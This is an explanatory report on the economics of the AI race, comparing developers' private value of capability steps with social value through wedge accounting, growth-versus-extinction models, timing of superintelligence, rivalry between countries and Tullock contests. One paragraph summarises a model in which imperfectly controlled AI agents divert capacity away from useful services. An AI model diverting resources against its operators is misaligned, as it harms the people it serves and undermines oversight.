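# Private and social value in the AI race: when competition is excessive and when it falls short

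## Private value, social value and the gap between them

A company that develops AI models must repeatedly decide whether to pay for another step in capability, which may be a larger training run, a new generation of model, or the computing capacity that makes either possible. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google all weigh what a step will earn them against what it will cost. The decision also affects other people. Users may get a better tool for less than it is worth to them, while rival developers may lose customers. People near a new data centre may have to live with its noise and its demand on the grid. If more capable systems carry some chance of a catastrophe, everyone is exposed to that risk.

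By late 2026, people were publicly disputing the pace of these steps. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a study of two competing AI firms, recounts that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the necessary tools. Whether a slower race would leave people better off depends on whether each step is worth more or less to its developer than to society as a whole, and by how much.

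### The basic terms

The *private value* of a step is what it is worth to the developer that takes it. The *social value* is what it is worth to everyone it affects, including the developer. The *wedge* is social value minus private value. The developer has too little reason to take the step when the wedge is positive and too much when it is negative.

To add up social value, economists use a benchmark called the *social planner*, an imagined decision-maker who counts all the gains and losses of a stated group. The total depends on which group is chosen. If an American developer takes profit from a Chinese one, a planner for the United States would count that profit as a gain, while a planner for the world would cancel it against the Chinese firm's loss.

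An *externality* is a gain or loss that a decision brings to other people and that the decider neither pays for nor gets paid for. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a simple case. A firm chooses how much capable AI to deploy and how much to spend on defence, knowing that a security breach would cost it money. The breach would also cost outsiders some fraction of the firm's loss. If that fraction is one half, a breach that costs the firm $1 costs society $1.50, but the firm considers only its own $1. In this model, a social planner who counts both losses solves the firm's problem with a heavier weight on breaches, and so deploys the same amount of AI or less.

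Externalities can also be benefits. *Consumer surplus* is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for an AI assistant and gets it for $20 has a monthly surplus of $30, none of which reaches the developer.

A *price effect*, a change in prices that moves money between buyers and sellers, is easy to mistake for an externality. When AI developers bid up the price of memory chips, other buyers pay more and chipmakers receive more by the same amount, so the planner records no loss on chips that would have been sold anyway. This happened in 2026, when Meta attributed one increase in its spending forecast to "expectations for higher component pricing", according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. The part of the increase that covered higher prices bought no extra computing power.

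Price effects become real losses when they push behaviour in a harmful direction. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investment in AI capacity that people control only imperfectly. Extra capacity changes wages and the risk that all investors share, and those changes encourage AI agents to divert more capacity away from useful services. Each investor takes wages and shared risk as given, while a social planner accounts for how investment changes them and therefore assigns a smaller production benefit to another unit of capacity.

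Some studies measure the race against a benchmark much narrower than a social planner's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the pace of racing developers with the common pace that would maximise their combined payoff, which this report calls the *joint-profit benchmark*. Gan states that this differs from a social optimum because it leaves out consumer surplus and any loss beyond the developers' own stakes. It therefore takes further argument to show that developers who race faster than this benchmark are also racing too fast for society.

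### The accounting for one step

A developer's decision needs only two numbers, the gain *p* and the cost *c*:

Private net value = *p* − *c*

The planner adds five more:

Social net value = *p* − *c* − *b* + *u* + *k* − *e* − *d*

| Term | Meaning | Who gains or loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | The developer's gain from the step | The developer |
| *c* | What the developer pays for the step | The developer |
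| *b* | Profit the developer takes from rivals (business stealing) | Rival developers |
| *u* | Users' gain beyond what they pay | Users |
| *k* | Findings that others reuse without paying (knowledge spillover) | Other developers, researchers and their customers |
| *e* | Costs of computing power that the developer does not pay | People near data centres, and others outside the deal |
| *d* | Expected catastrophe loss borne by others | Everyone except the developer |

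The term *b* is subtracted because *p* counts all the profit the step brings in, including profit that a rival would otherwise have earned. That part has only moved from one company to another, so *p* − *b* is the new profit. No such correction is needed when a company displaces its own older product, because it bears the loss itself. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* describes how Google put more AI into its search engine to keep up with chatbots, and how the popularity of that feature has hurt the profitability of search. Google's *p* is already net of that damage. If a start-up had done the same damage to Google, the start-up would have ignored it, but the planner would have counted it in *b*.

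The knowledge spillovers counted in *k* are easiest to see when a developer withholds them. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Whatever that information would have saved other developers is a spillover that never took place. It might not have been a pure gain, since faster rivals can also raise *d*.

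The same benefit can be counted twice, once under *u* and once under *k*. Suppose a developer publishes a technique that saves a rival 5, and the rival keeps 2 and passes 3 on to its customers through lower prices. The spillover is worth 5, but entering the rival's saving of 5 under *k* and the customers' gain of 3 under *u* gives 8, because the 3 is counted twice. A workable rule is to put all benefits from reuse of the findings under *k*, whoever ends up with the money, and to keep *u* for what users gain from the step itself. Price cuts can lead to a related mistake. If a new model forces rivals to charge less, their lost profit belongs in *b* and their customers' equal saving belongs in *u*. The two cancel out, so entering only one would show a net loss or gain where there is none.

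The catastrophe term, *d*, is the expected loss to others, or the added probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of their loss. A step that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster in which others lose 50,000 has *d* = 5. The developer's own expected loss is already included in *p*. Researchers use hazard models to estimate the probability, while the size of the loss depends heavily on how much weight a planner gives to survival and to future people.

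Each term is the difference between what happens with the step and what would have happened without it. This matters most when a rival is close behind. If a competitor would release an equally good model three months later, *u* should include only the value to users of getting access three months earlier. The developer's *p* may far exceed three months of sales if releasing first wins customers permanently, a possibility examined in work on contest models.

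The formula also simplifies by treating all of *c* as resources used up, but part of what a developer pays for chips is the chipmaker's profit margin, which is only a transfer. Where margins are large, the formula overstates the cost to society.

Taking private net value away from social net value removes both *p* and *c*:

Wedge = *u* + *k* − *b* − *e* − *d*

The sign of the wedge gives the direction in which a developer's choice can go wrong. The choice does go wrong when the wedge is large enough to outweigh the step's private net value, so that private and social net value have opposite signs. If a step has a private net value of +20 and a wedge of −3, the developer takes it, and its social net value is still positive at +17.

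### Two worked cases

Both cases below have a cost of 8, and the terms *k*, *e* and *d* are zero. The numbers are invented.

| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's gain, *p* | 10 | 6 |
| Cost, *c* | 8 | 8 |
| Profit taken from rivals, *b* | 6 | 2 |
| Users' uncaptured gain, *u* | 3 | 12 |
| Private net value, *p* − *c* | +2 | −2 |
| All developers together, *p* − *c* − *b* | −4 | −4 |
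| Social net value | −1 | +8 |

In Case A, the developer takes the step because it earns 2. Society loses 1, because 6 of the developer's 10 came from rivals, and the remaining 4 plus the users' 3 do not cover the cost of 8. In Case B, the developer skips the step because it would lose 2, although society would have gained 8.

New profit, *p* − *b*, is 4 in both cases and the cost is 8 in both, so the two steps have the same effect on the industry's total profits and costs. The developer prefers Case A only because it can take more profit from rivals, which benefits no one else, and it ignores the users' gain of 12 in Case B. Competition can produce both errors in the same industry, and even in the same company in the same year.

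The row for all developers together shows why the joint-profit benchmark must be used with care. Developers who agreed to act in their common interest would refuse both steps. That would be the right choice in Case A, but in Case B it would deprive the public of a benefit. An agreement to slow down designed only by developers could fail in the same way, unless a catastrophe term or some other cost outweighs what users lose.

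### Total value, marginal value and composition

People who argue about the AI race often confuse three questions. The first is whether AI is worth having at all, which depends on its *total value*, summed over every step so far. The second is whether the last unit of effort is worth its cost, which depends on its *marginal value*. The third is whether the effort goes to the right things, which is a question of *composition*. Effort can go to the wrong things even when the amount of effort is right.

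Suppose five successive steps in developing a technology have net social values of 40, 20, 8, −1 and −6. The technology is worth 61 to society after all five steps, but it would have been worth 68 if developers had stopped after three. A race that runs through all five is excessive by two steps, yet it still produces something very valuable. An enthusiast who cites the 61 and a critic who cites the −6 can both be right, because the first figure is the total value and the second is the value of the last step alone.

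Most evidence of AI's benefits concerns their total value. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose systems already have useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, and that at least 700 million people use the leading ones every week. That is a strong reason to be glad the technology exists, but a planner can learn little from it about whether the next training run should start this month or next year.

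Total spending is a poor guide to whether a race is too fast, because developers can divide the same budget in different ways. Gan's model splits a developer's computing power among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. At full speed, Gan assumes 50 percent for capabilities and 5 percent for safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. Moving ten percentage points from capabilities to safety would change the pace and danger of development without changing the budget.

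### Spending and speed in late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of the money goes to AI, though much of the capacity serves cloud customers and never trains a new model. Some estimates are higher because they include more companies, such as those from Moody's, in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, and TrendForce, in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range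 of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports that objection with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI manages far shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply.

| Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion | Company guidance for 2026 and a personal guess for 2027, both in Fitzgerald |
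| The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion | Moody's, in Key4biz |
| The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | TrendForce, in Telecompaper |

In the accounting above, these sums are part of *c*, and they suggest that the companies expect a *p* at least as large. Investors are less sure. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Their doubt is about *p* − *c* and does not affect the wedge. A developer that wrongly expects a gain of 10 from the step in Case B will take it, losing 2 of its shareholders' money but leaving society 8 better off.

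## How a planner values one more step in AI capability

To work out what a step in AI capability is worth to society, a planner must value things that nobody buys or sells, such as an extra decade of life or a small chance that everyone dies. A step can raise *consumption*, meaning everything people use and enjoy, and help medicine lengthen lives. Delay postpones both benefits, and some people die before receiving them. The step may also raise the chance of a catastrophe. A planner who is unsure how large that chance is can learn more by waiting, and the knowledge is most valuable when a mistake would be irreversible.

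Economists and philosophers have modeled each of these considerations. They reach very different conclusions, mostly because they count different people's welfare or make different assumptions about what waiting achieves.

### How much risk extra consumption can justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs the growth that AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, begins with a very simple model. Running advanced AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption permanently by a fraction *g* and carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. A planner who wants the highest expected well-being keeps going as long as

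*g* > *δ* × *v*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.

By the same rule, a single step in AI capability that permanently raises consumption by 1 percent is worth an extinction risk of up to one sixth of 1 percent, or about 1 in 600.

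As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. If Americans became twice as rich, *v* would rise from 6 to 6.7 at *γ* = 1 and to 13 at *γ* = 2. With *v* at 13, a further 1 percent of consumption would justify a risk of only about 1 in 1,300.

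This difference grows over many steps. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries an extinction risk of 1 percent a year. At *γ* = 1, the planner runs it for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts at either value of *γ*, since 2 percent times 6 is 12 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent gain. Jones says he made up the two risk rates to show how sensitive the answer is.

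In a second model, the planner chooses once between adopting AI, which carries a one-off risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk that Jones finds worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate unchanged | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
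| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1 percent for unlimited consumption is low partly because well-being in the model has a ceiling. At *γ* = 2 the ceiling is 7 units and the average American is already at 6, so infinite wealth can add at most one seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway once the planner discounts the future, which leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1 percent, for AI to add.

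The ceiling does not apply to longer life. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 30.4 percent. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, and it holds only if people could not get the same medical progress more safely.

Jones points out two limits of his model. The planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad, while many people would find the second far worse. The model also allows only a choice between now and never, although waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow a pause and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing is optimal in some of the cases.

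### What a planner would pay for safety

A planner can spend money to reduce the risk of a step. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and calculates how much people should spend to make it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

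In the baseline case there is a 1 percent risk of extinction about a decade away, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of what can be removed. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years, or over $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its income in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3 percent.

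These sums count only the survival of people already alive, and they depend on whether spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the other main assumptions, and optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of income. In a third of the simulations, the optimal amount was zero because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline case, the planner would spend nothing.

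### Waiting to learn before an irreversible choice

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, study a planner who does not know whether a new technology will cause a disaster. The economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and they keep suffering the damage.

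Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. In the main numerical example, the planner initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. It would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The planner updates this belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, and the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The planner lets the safest sectors switch first. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years and nearly 30 percent after 30. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

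If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows along with a technology's abilities, so a planner should adopt a better one more slowly. Waiting a year means giving up the first year of output to protect the rest, and that year matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. At their discount rate of 4 percent a year, the first year makes up about 1.4 percent of the technology's total discounted value if growth is 2.6 percent, and only about 0.2 percent if growth is 3.8 percent.

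Companies in the model switch too early because they bear only some of the damage. In one illustration, a company whose sector would suffer damage worth four times its output counts only half of that damage. Companies can also switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform may profit from AI-made disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so it would switch early when the planner would want it to switch late.

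The result depends on how much damage a disaster would do. If it would destroy less value in a sector than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason for more adoption. The result depends just as much on the model's assumption that knowledge comes with time, however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may teach people how to use a technology safely, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

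In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the planner can wait without slowing progress. The model is therefore better evidence for caution in deploying AI than for caution in training it. A planner who could learn about the dangers of the next AI system only by building it would have less reason to wait.

### The cost of delay to people alive now

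About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if a much more capable AI had arrived sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom centres his analysis on this possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have an operation, when both having it and refusing it are dangerous.

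Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would stop ageing and raise that to 1,400. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below about 33 percent.

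Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom's planner weighs each year's fall in risk against the deaths in that year. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. If a launch now carries a 20 percent risk and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. The 2.5 percent who die that year each lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which also comes to about 2 points, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the planner waits 9.4 years. Either way, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

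*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for safety work that cuts the risk by a tenth each year:

| Risk at the start | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

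Bostrom then separates developing the system from deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the planner should develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. A step in capability can thus have high social value even when its immediate release does not, provided that the developer pauses, which it may be unable to do if a rival is close behind.

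Bostrom's argument explicitly counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Even among the living, the best launch date differs, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that the race will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

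### When speed shortens the dangerous period

Jones's model of AI and growth assumes that doing without AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to this kind of assumption because a society that stops developing technology stays exposed to any dangerous technology that already exists. Faster progress can bring a remedy sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety, just as *v* rises with wealth in Jones's rule. Risk may then follow a *Kuznets curve*, rising at first as technology advances and falling once society is rich enough to protect itself. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

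Suppose, as an invented example, that an existing technology carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year until researchers find a remedy, which will take them 40 years. The total risk is about 18 percent. If all research went twice as fast, the remedy would arrive in 20 years and the total risk would fall to under 10 percent. But the faster pace may itself be dangerous. If it doubled the yearly risk to 1 percent, the total would be back at about 18 percent, and any larger increase would make acceleration harmful.

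*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an earlier version, specifies a "sector-neutral" acceleration, one that speeds up all technologies alike. A race in AI capabilities may not have this effect. A step that makes AI systems more powerful this year without advancing safety research brings the danger forward but not the remedy. The argument fits better if AI becomes a general research tool that speeds up safety work, medicine and defence as much as it speeds up AI itself.

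Critics also doubt that wealth will make societies careful. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the original model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of that model, argued that governments, however rich, will build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Aschenbrenner wrote in the original paper that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research fall quickly.

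### Private and social discount rates

A *discount rate* is the percentage by which a gain or loss counts for less with each year it lies in the future. A loss of $100 in 20 years counts as about $67 today at a rate of 2 percent, and about $10 at 12 percent. Companies usually apply higher rates than planners do because investors want compensation for the risk of failure. Part of the difference is justified, since society also loses when an expensive project fails. Acemoglu and Lensman's 4 percent is high for a planner. Jones uses 1 percent in his work on safety spending, and Bostrom tries 0, 1.5 and 3 percent.

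A higher discount rate increases the loss from holding back a finished product. If benefits grow by 3.8 percent a year, a planner who discounts at 4 percent loses about 0.2 percent of the benefits' total value by waiting a year. A company that discounts at 12 percent loses about 8 percent, not counting the risk that a rival gets ahead. The company also gives little weight to harm that would appear only in 20 years.

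The same company has less reason to fund research that is slow to produce returns. A project that costs $50 million now and returns $100 million in 20 years is worth doing at a discount rate of 2 percent but not at 12 percent. High private discount rates can therefore lead to too many quick releases and too little long-term research, possibly including too little safety research.

A lower discount rate can make a planner either more or less cautious. In Jones's case of unlimited consumption at *γ* = 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. The 91.2 percent figure comes from a model in which fewer deaths make the population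 grow faster forever. In Jones's simpler model with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

Bostrom finds a similar reversal in the effect of discounting. If AI only lengthens life, discounting pushes the launch date back, since most of the extra years are far away. But discounting can bring the date forward if AI also makes life much better, because an impatient planner wants the improvement soon.

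### One step, four planners

The choice of planner can matter more than any of these numbers. In an invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars, a developer in country A has only one rival, which is in country B. One more step in capability costs the developer 8 and brings it 18, of which 10 is profit taken from the rival. Users gain 4 in country A and 10 in country B beyond what they pay. The step also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, with an expected loss of 1 for the rival, 3 for other people in A and 6 for other people in B. Counting the people who would never be born adds an expected loss of 90. The developer's private net value, after its own expected loss, is +10.

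| Planner | Calculation | Value of the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developers jointly | 18 − 8 − 10 − 1 | −1 |
| Country A | 18 − 8 + 4 − 3 | +11 |
| The world now | 18 − 8 − 10 + 14 − 10 | +4 |
| The world with future generations | 4 − 90 | −86 |

A planner acting for the two developers jointly would refuse the step because it only shifts profit between them while adding to a danger they share. Gan's joint-profit benchmark uses this kind of valuation. Country A's planner values the step most, since the lost profit and most of the danger fall on foreigners. A planner acting for everyone alive now would still take the step, but only because users gain so much.

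The last planner rejects it because of the 90, and the size of that number is largely a moral choice. In Jones's work, counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of income. Giving full weight to every generation that might live would raise it much further. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on that full weighting, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They also consider it unnecessary, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

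A planner who leaves out future people will find gambling on AI more attractive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* examines how much risk it is rational to accept when deploying a very capable AI. A risk of a few percent can be reasonable for humanity as a whole, but selfish people who want to survive should accept more, because their lives are short and a successful AI might extend them.

A step can still be worth taking when the planner counts the future. If this one also removed an equally large danger later on, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner think faster progress can, the expected losses would cancel out and the step would be worth +14 even to a planner who cares about all later generations.

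### Countries in rivalry

In the table, the step is worth taking both for country A and for the world as a whole. The two results can differ when the step brings military or political power. Suppose a step is worth 1, after costs, to the country that takes it, and brings an expected catastrophe loss of 3 to each of two countries, A and B. It also shifts security worth 8 to the country that takes it from the other. If only A takes the step, A gains 1 − 3 + 8 = 6 and B loses 3 + 8 = 11, so together they lose 5.

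| | B holds back | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −11, B: +6 |
| A advances | A: +6, B: −11 | A: −5, B: −5 |

Each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. But if both advance, the shifts in security cancel out and each country is left with the danger from two steps, a loss of 5. A planner for one country who takes the other's behaviour as given would therefore approve a step that a planner for both countries would reject.

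These numbers support a serious security argument for speed. If B will advance in any case, A loses 11 by holding back and 5 by advancing, so holding back would be a poor way for A's government to protect its citizens. The stakes may also be higher than in the example. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, describes how a lead could grow if AI systems began to speed up their own development. A developer that started one year ahead might soon be effectively many years ahead, and the country behind might never catch up.

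One country's loss of security also need not equal the other's gain. If B would use its lead to conquer A, the people of A might lose far more than the people of B would gain. In that case, even a planner for the whole world would want A to keep up. The same planner might favour a step by the more careful country if it made a reckless step by the other less likely.

The argument is much weaker if B is advancing mainly because A is. If B would hold back for as long as it could see A holding back, A would be choosing between 0 and −5. Moving faster also adds little security if B can quickly steal or copy the result, because A loses its lead while the added danger remains. Ord expects it to become easier for the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence as existing systems make the danger visible, though he thinks an immediate deal on self-improving AI may be harder.

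## Racing for a prize: rivals' lost profit and duplicated work

When two countries both advance, the security each takes from the other cancels out, and the same can happen to profit. An AI developer that spends 8 to win customers worth 10 from a rival gains 2. If the rival then spends 8 to win them back, both companies have the customers they started with, but together they have spent 16. This transferred profit is *b* in the earlier accounting, and the chance to win it can lead companies to spend heavily on work that adds little.

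This kind of spending looks like any other investment in a company's accounts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an evaluation of whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive, since a company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. Its simple payback test requires each year's AI revenue to cover that year's share of the equipment's cost, plus running costs and the cost of capital. A data centre that costs 100, lasts four years, takes 15 a year to run and has a 10 percent cost of capital must earn 25 + 15 + 10 = 50 a year. A company passes the test whether the 50 comes from new customers or from customers who would otherwise have left for a rival, but the industry gains revenue only in the first case.

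### A contest for a fixed prize

A contest is a competition in which every entrant pays for its effort, win or lose, and relative effort decides who gets the prize. In the standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If it spends *x* while its rivals together spend *y*, and the prize is *V*, its expected profit is

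*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by *y* / (*x* + *y*)². The developer keeps spending until that extra chance is worth exactly the dollar it costs:

*V* × *y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1

With *n* equal developers, everyone chooses the same *x*, so *y* is (*n* − 1) × *x*. Solving for *x* gives

Spending by each developer = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

Spending by all together = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*

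When three developers compete for a prize of 90, each spends 20, for a total of 60. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth 30, so its expected profit is 10. No developer can increase its expected profit by changing only its own spending. Spending 21 would raise its expected winnings to 30.98, and spending 19 would lower them to 28.98, but either would reduce its expected profit to 9.98.

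| Developers | Each spends | Total spending | Combined expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 22.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 72 | 18 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 81 | 9 |

As more developers join, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the value of the prize. They would be better off as a group if they spent almost nothing and drew lots, since one of them gets the 90 in any case. The last dollar each developer spends raises its own expected prize by one dollar and lowers its rivals' combined expected prize by the same amount, so the private gain at the margin comes entirely from business stealing.

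The total also depends on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) uses a more general form, with an "impact function" that converts each player's effort into weight in the contest. If the weight is spending raised to the power *r*, each developer spends *r* times the amount in the formula above. At *r* = 0.5, doubling spending raises a developer's weight by only 41 percent, and three developers competing for 90 spend 30 in total. At *r* = 1.5, they spend all 90 and expect no profit. The value of *r* is higher in a market where most customers switch to whichever model is slightly better than in one where customers stay with the supplier they know.

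Mistaken beliefs change the total too. Three developers who all think the prize is 120 when it is really 90 will spend 80.

### One race, two verdicts

Whether 60 is too much for society depends on what the spending produces. Suppose total spending *X* is worth 2*a*√*X* to everyone affected, where *a* measures how useful the work is. The square root gives diminishing returns, since doubling the value takes four times the spending. The next dollar is worth *a*/√*X*, so a planner would stop when this falls to 1, at *X* = *a*².

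| Usefulness, *a* | Planner's choice | Developers' total | Social value of the developers' last dollar | Loss from the wrong total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 36 | 60 | 0.77 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 1.29 | 5.1 |

The developers do the same thing in both rows because they don't take *a* into account, yet the race is excessive in the first row and falls short in the second. In the earlier accounting, the last dollar has *p* = 1, *c* = 1 and *b* = 1, which net to −1, so society gains only if the benefit to users and other researchers is worth more than 1. With a prize of 90 and three developers, the race goes from excessive to falling short when *a* passes about 7.7.

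The prize, the number of developers and their total spending are not enough to determine whether the industry is above or below 7.7. Evidence of fierce competition for customers therefore shows that *b* is large, but not that the race is too big. Settling that requires estimates of what users and other researchers gain, and of any harm the work does, such as a danger of catastrophe that all developers share.

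### Gains from being first

Some of the prize in a race goes to whoever finds something out first. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer distinguished discovery, which reveals something that might have stayed hidden, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will learn anyway. Foreknowledge can be very profitable even when it produces nothing.

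Suppose a developer learns a month before anyone else that the next generation of models will need far more memory chips. It buys chips for 100 that will soon cost 130. The developer gains 30 and the seller misses out on 30, while the number of chips stays the same. If the developer spent 20 to get the information early, society has lost 20. The result would be different if the news reached chipmakers in time for them to produce more.

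Hirshleifer also pointed out that inventors can profit from the price changes their inventions will cause. Eli Whitney's cotton gin made land suitable for cotton more valuable, so Whitney could in principle have bought such land before revealing the machine. An inventor who can trade this way may earn more than the invention is worth to society. This possibility contradicted a common argument of the time that inventors always earn too little because others copy them.

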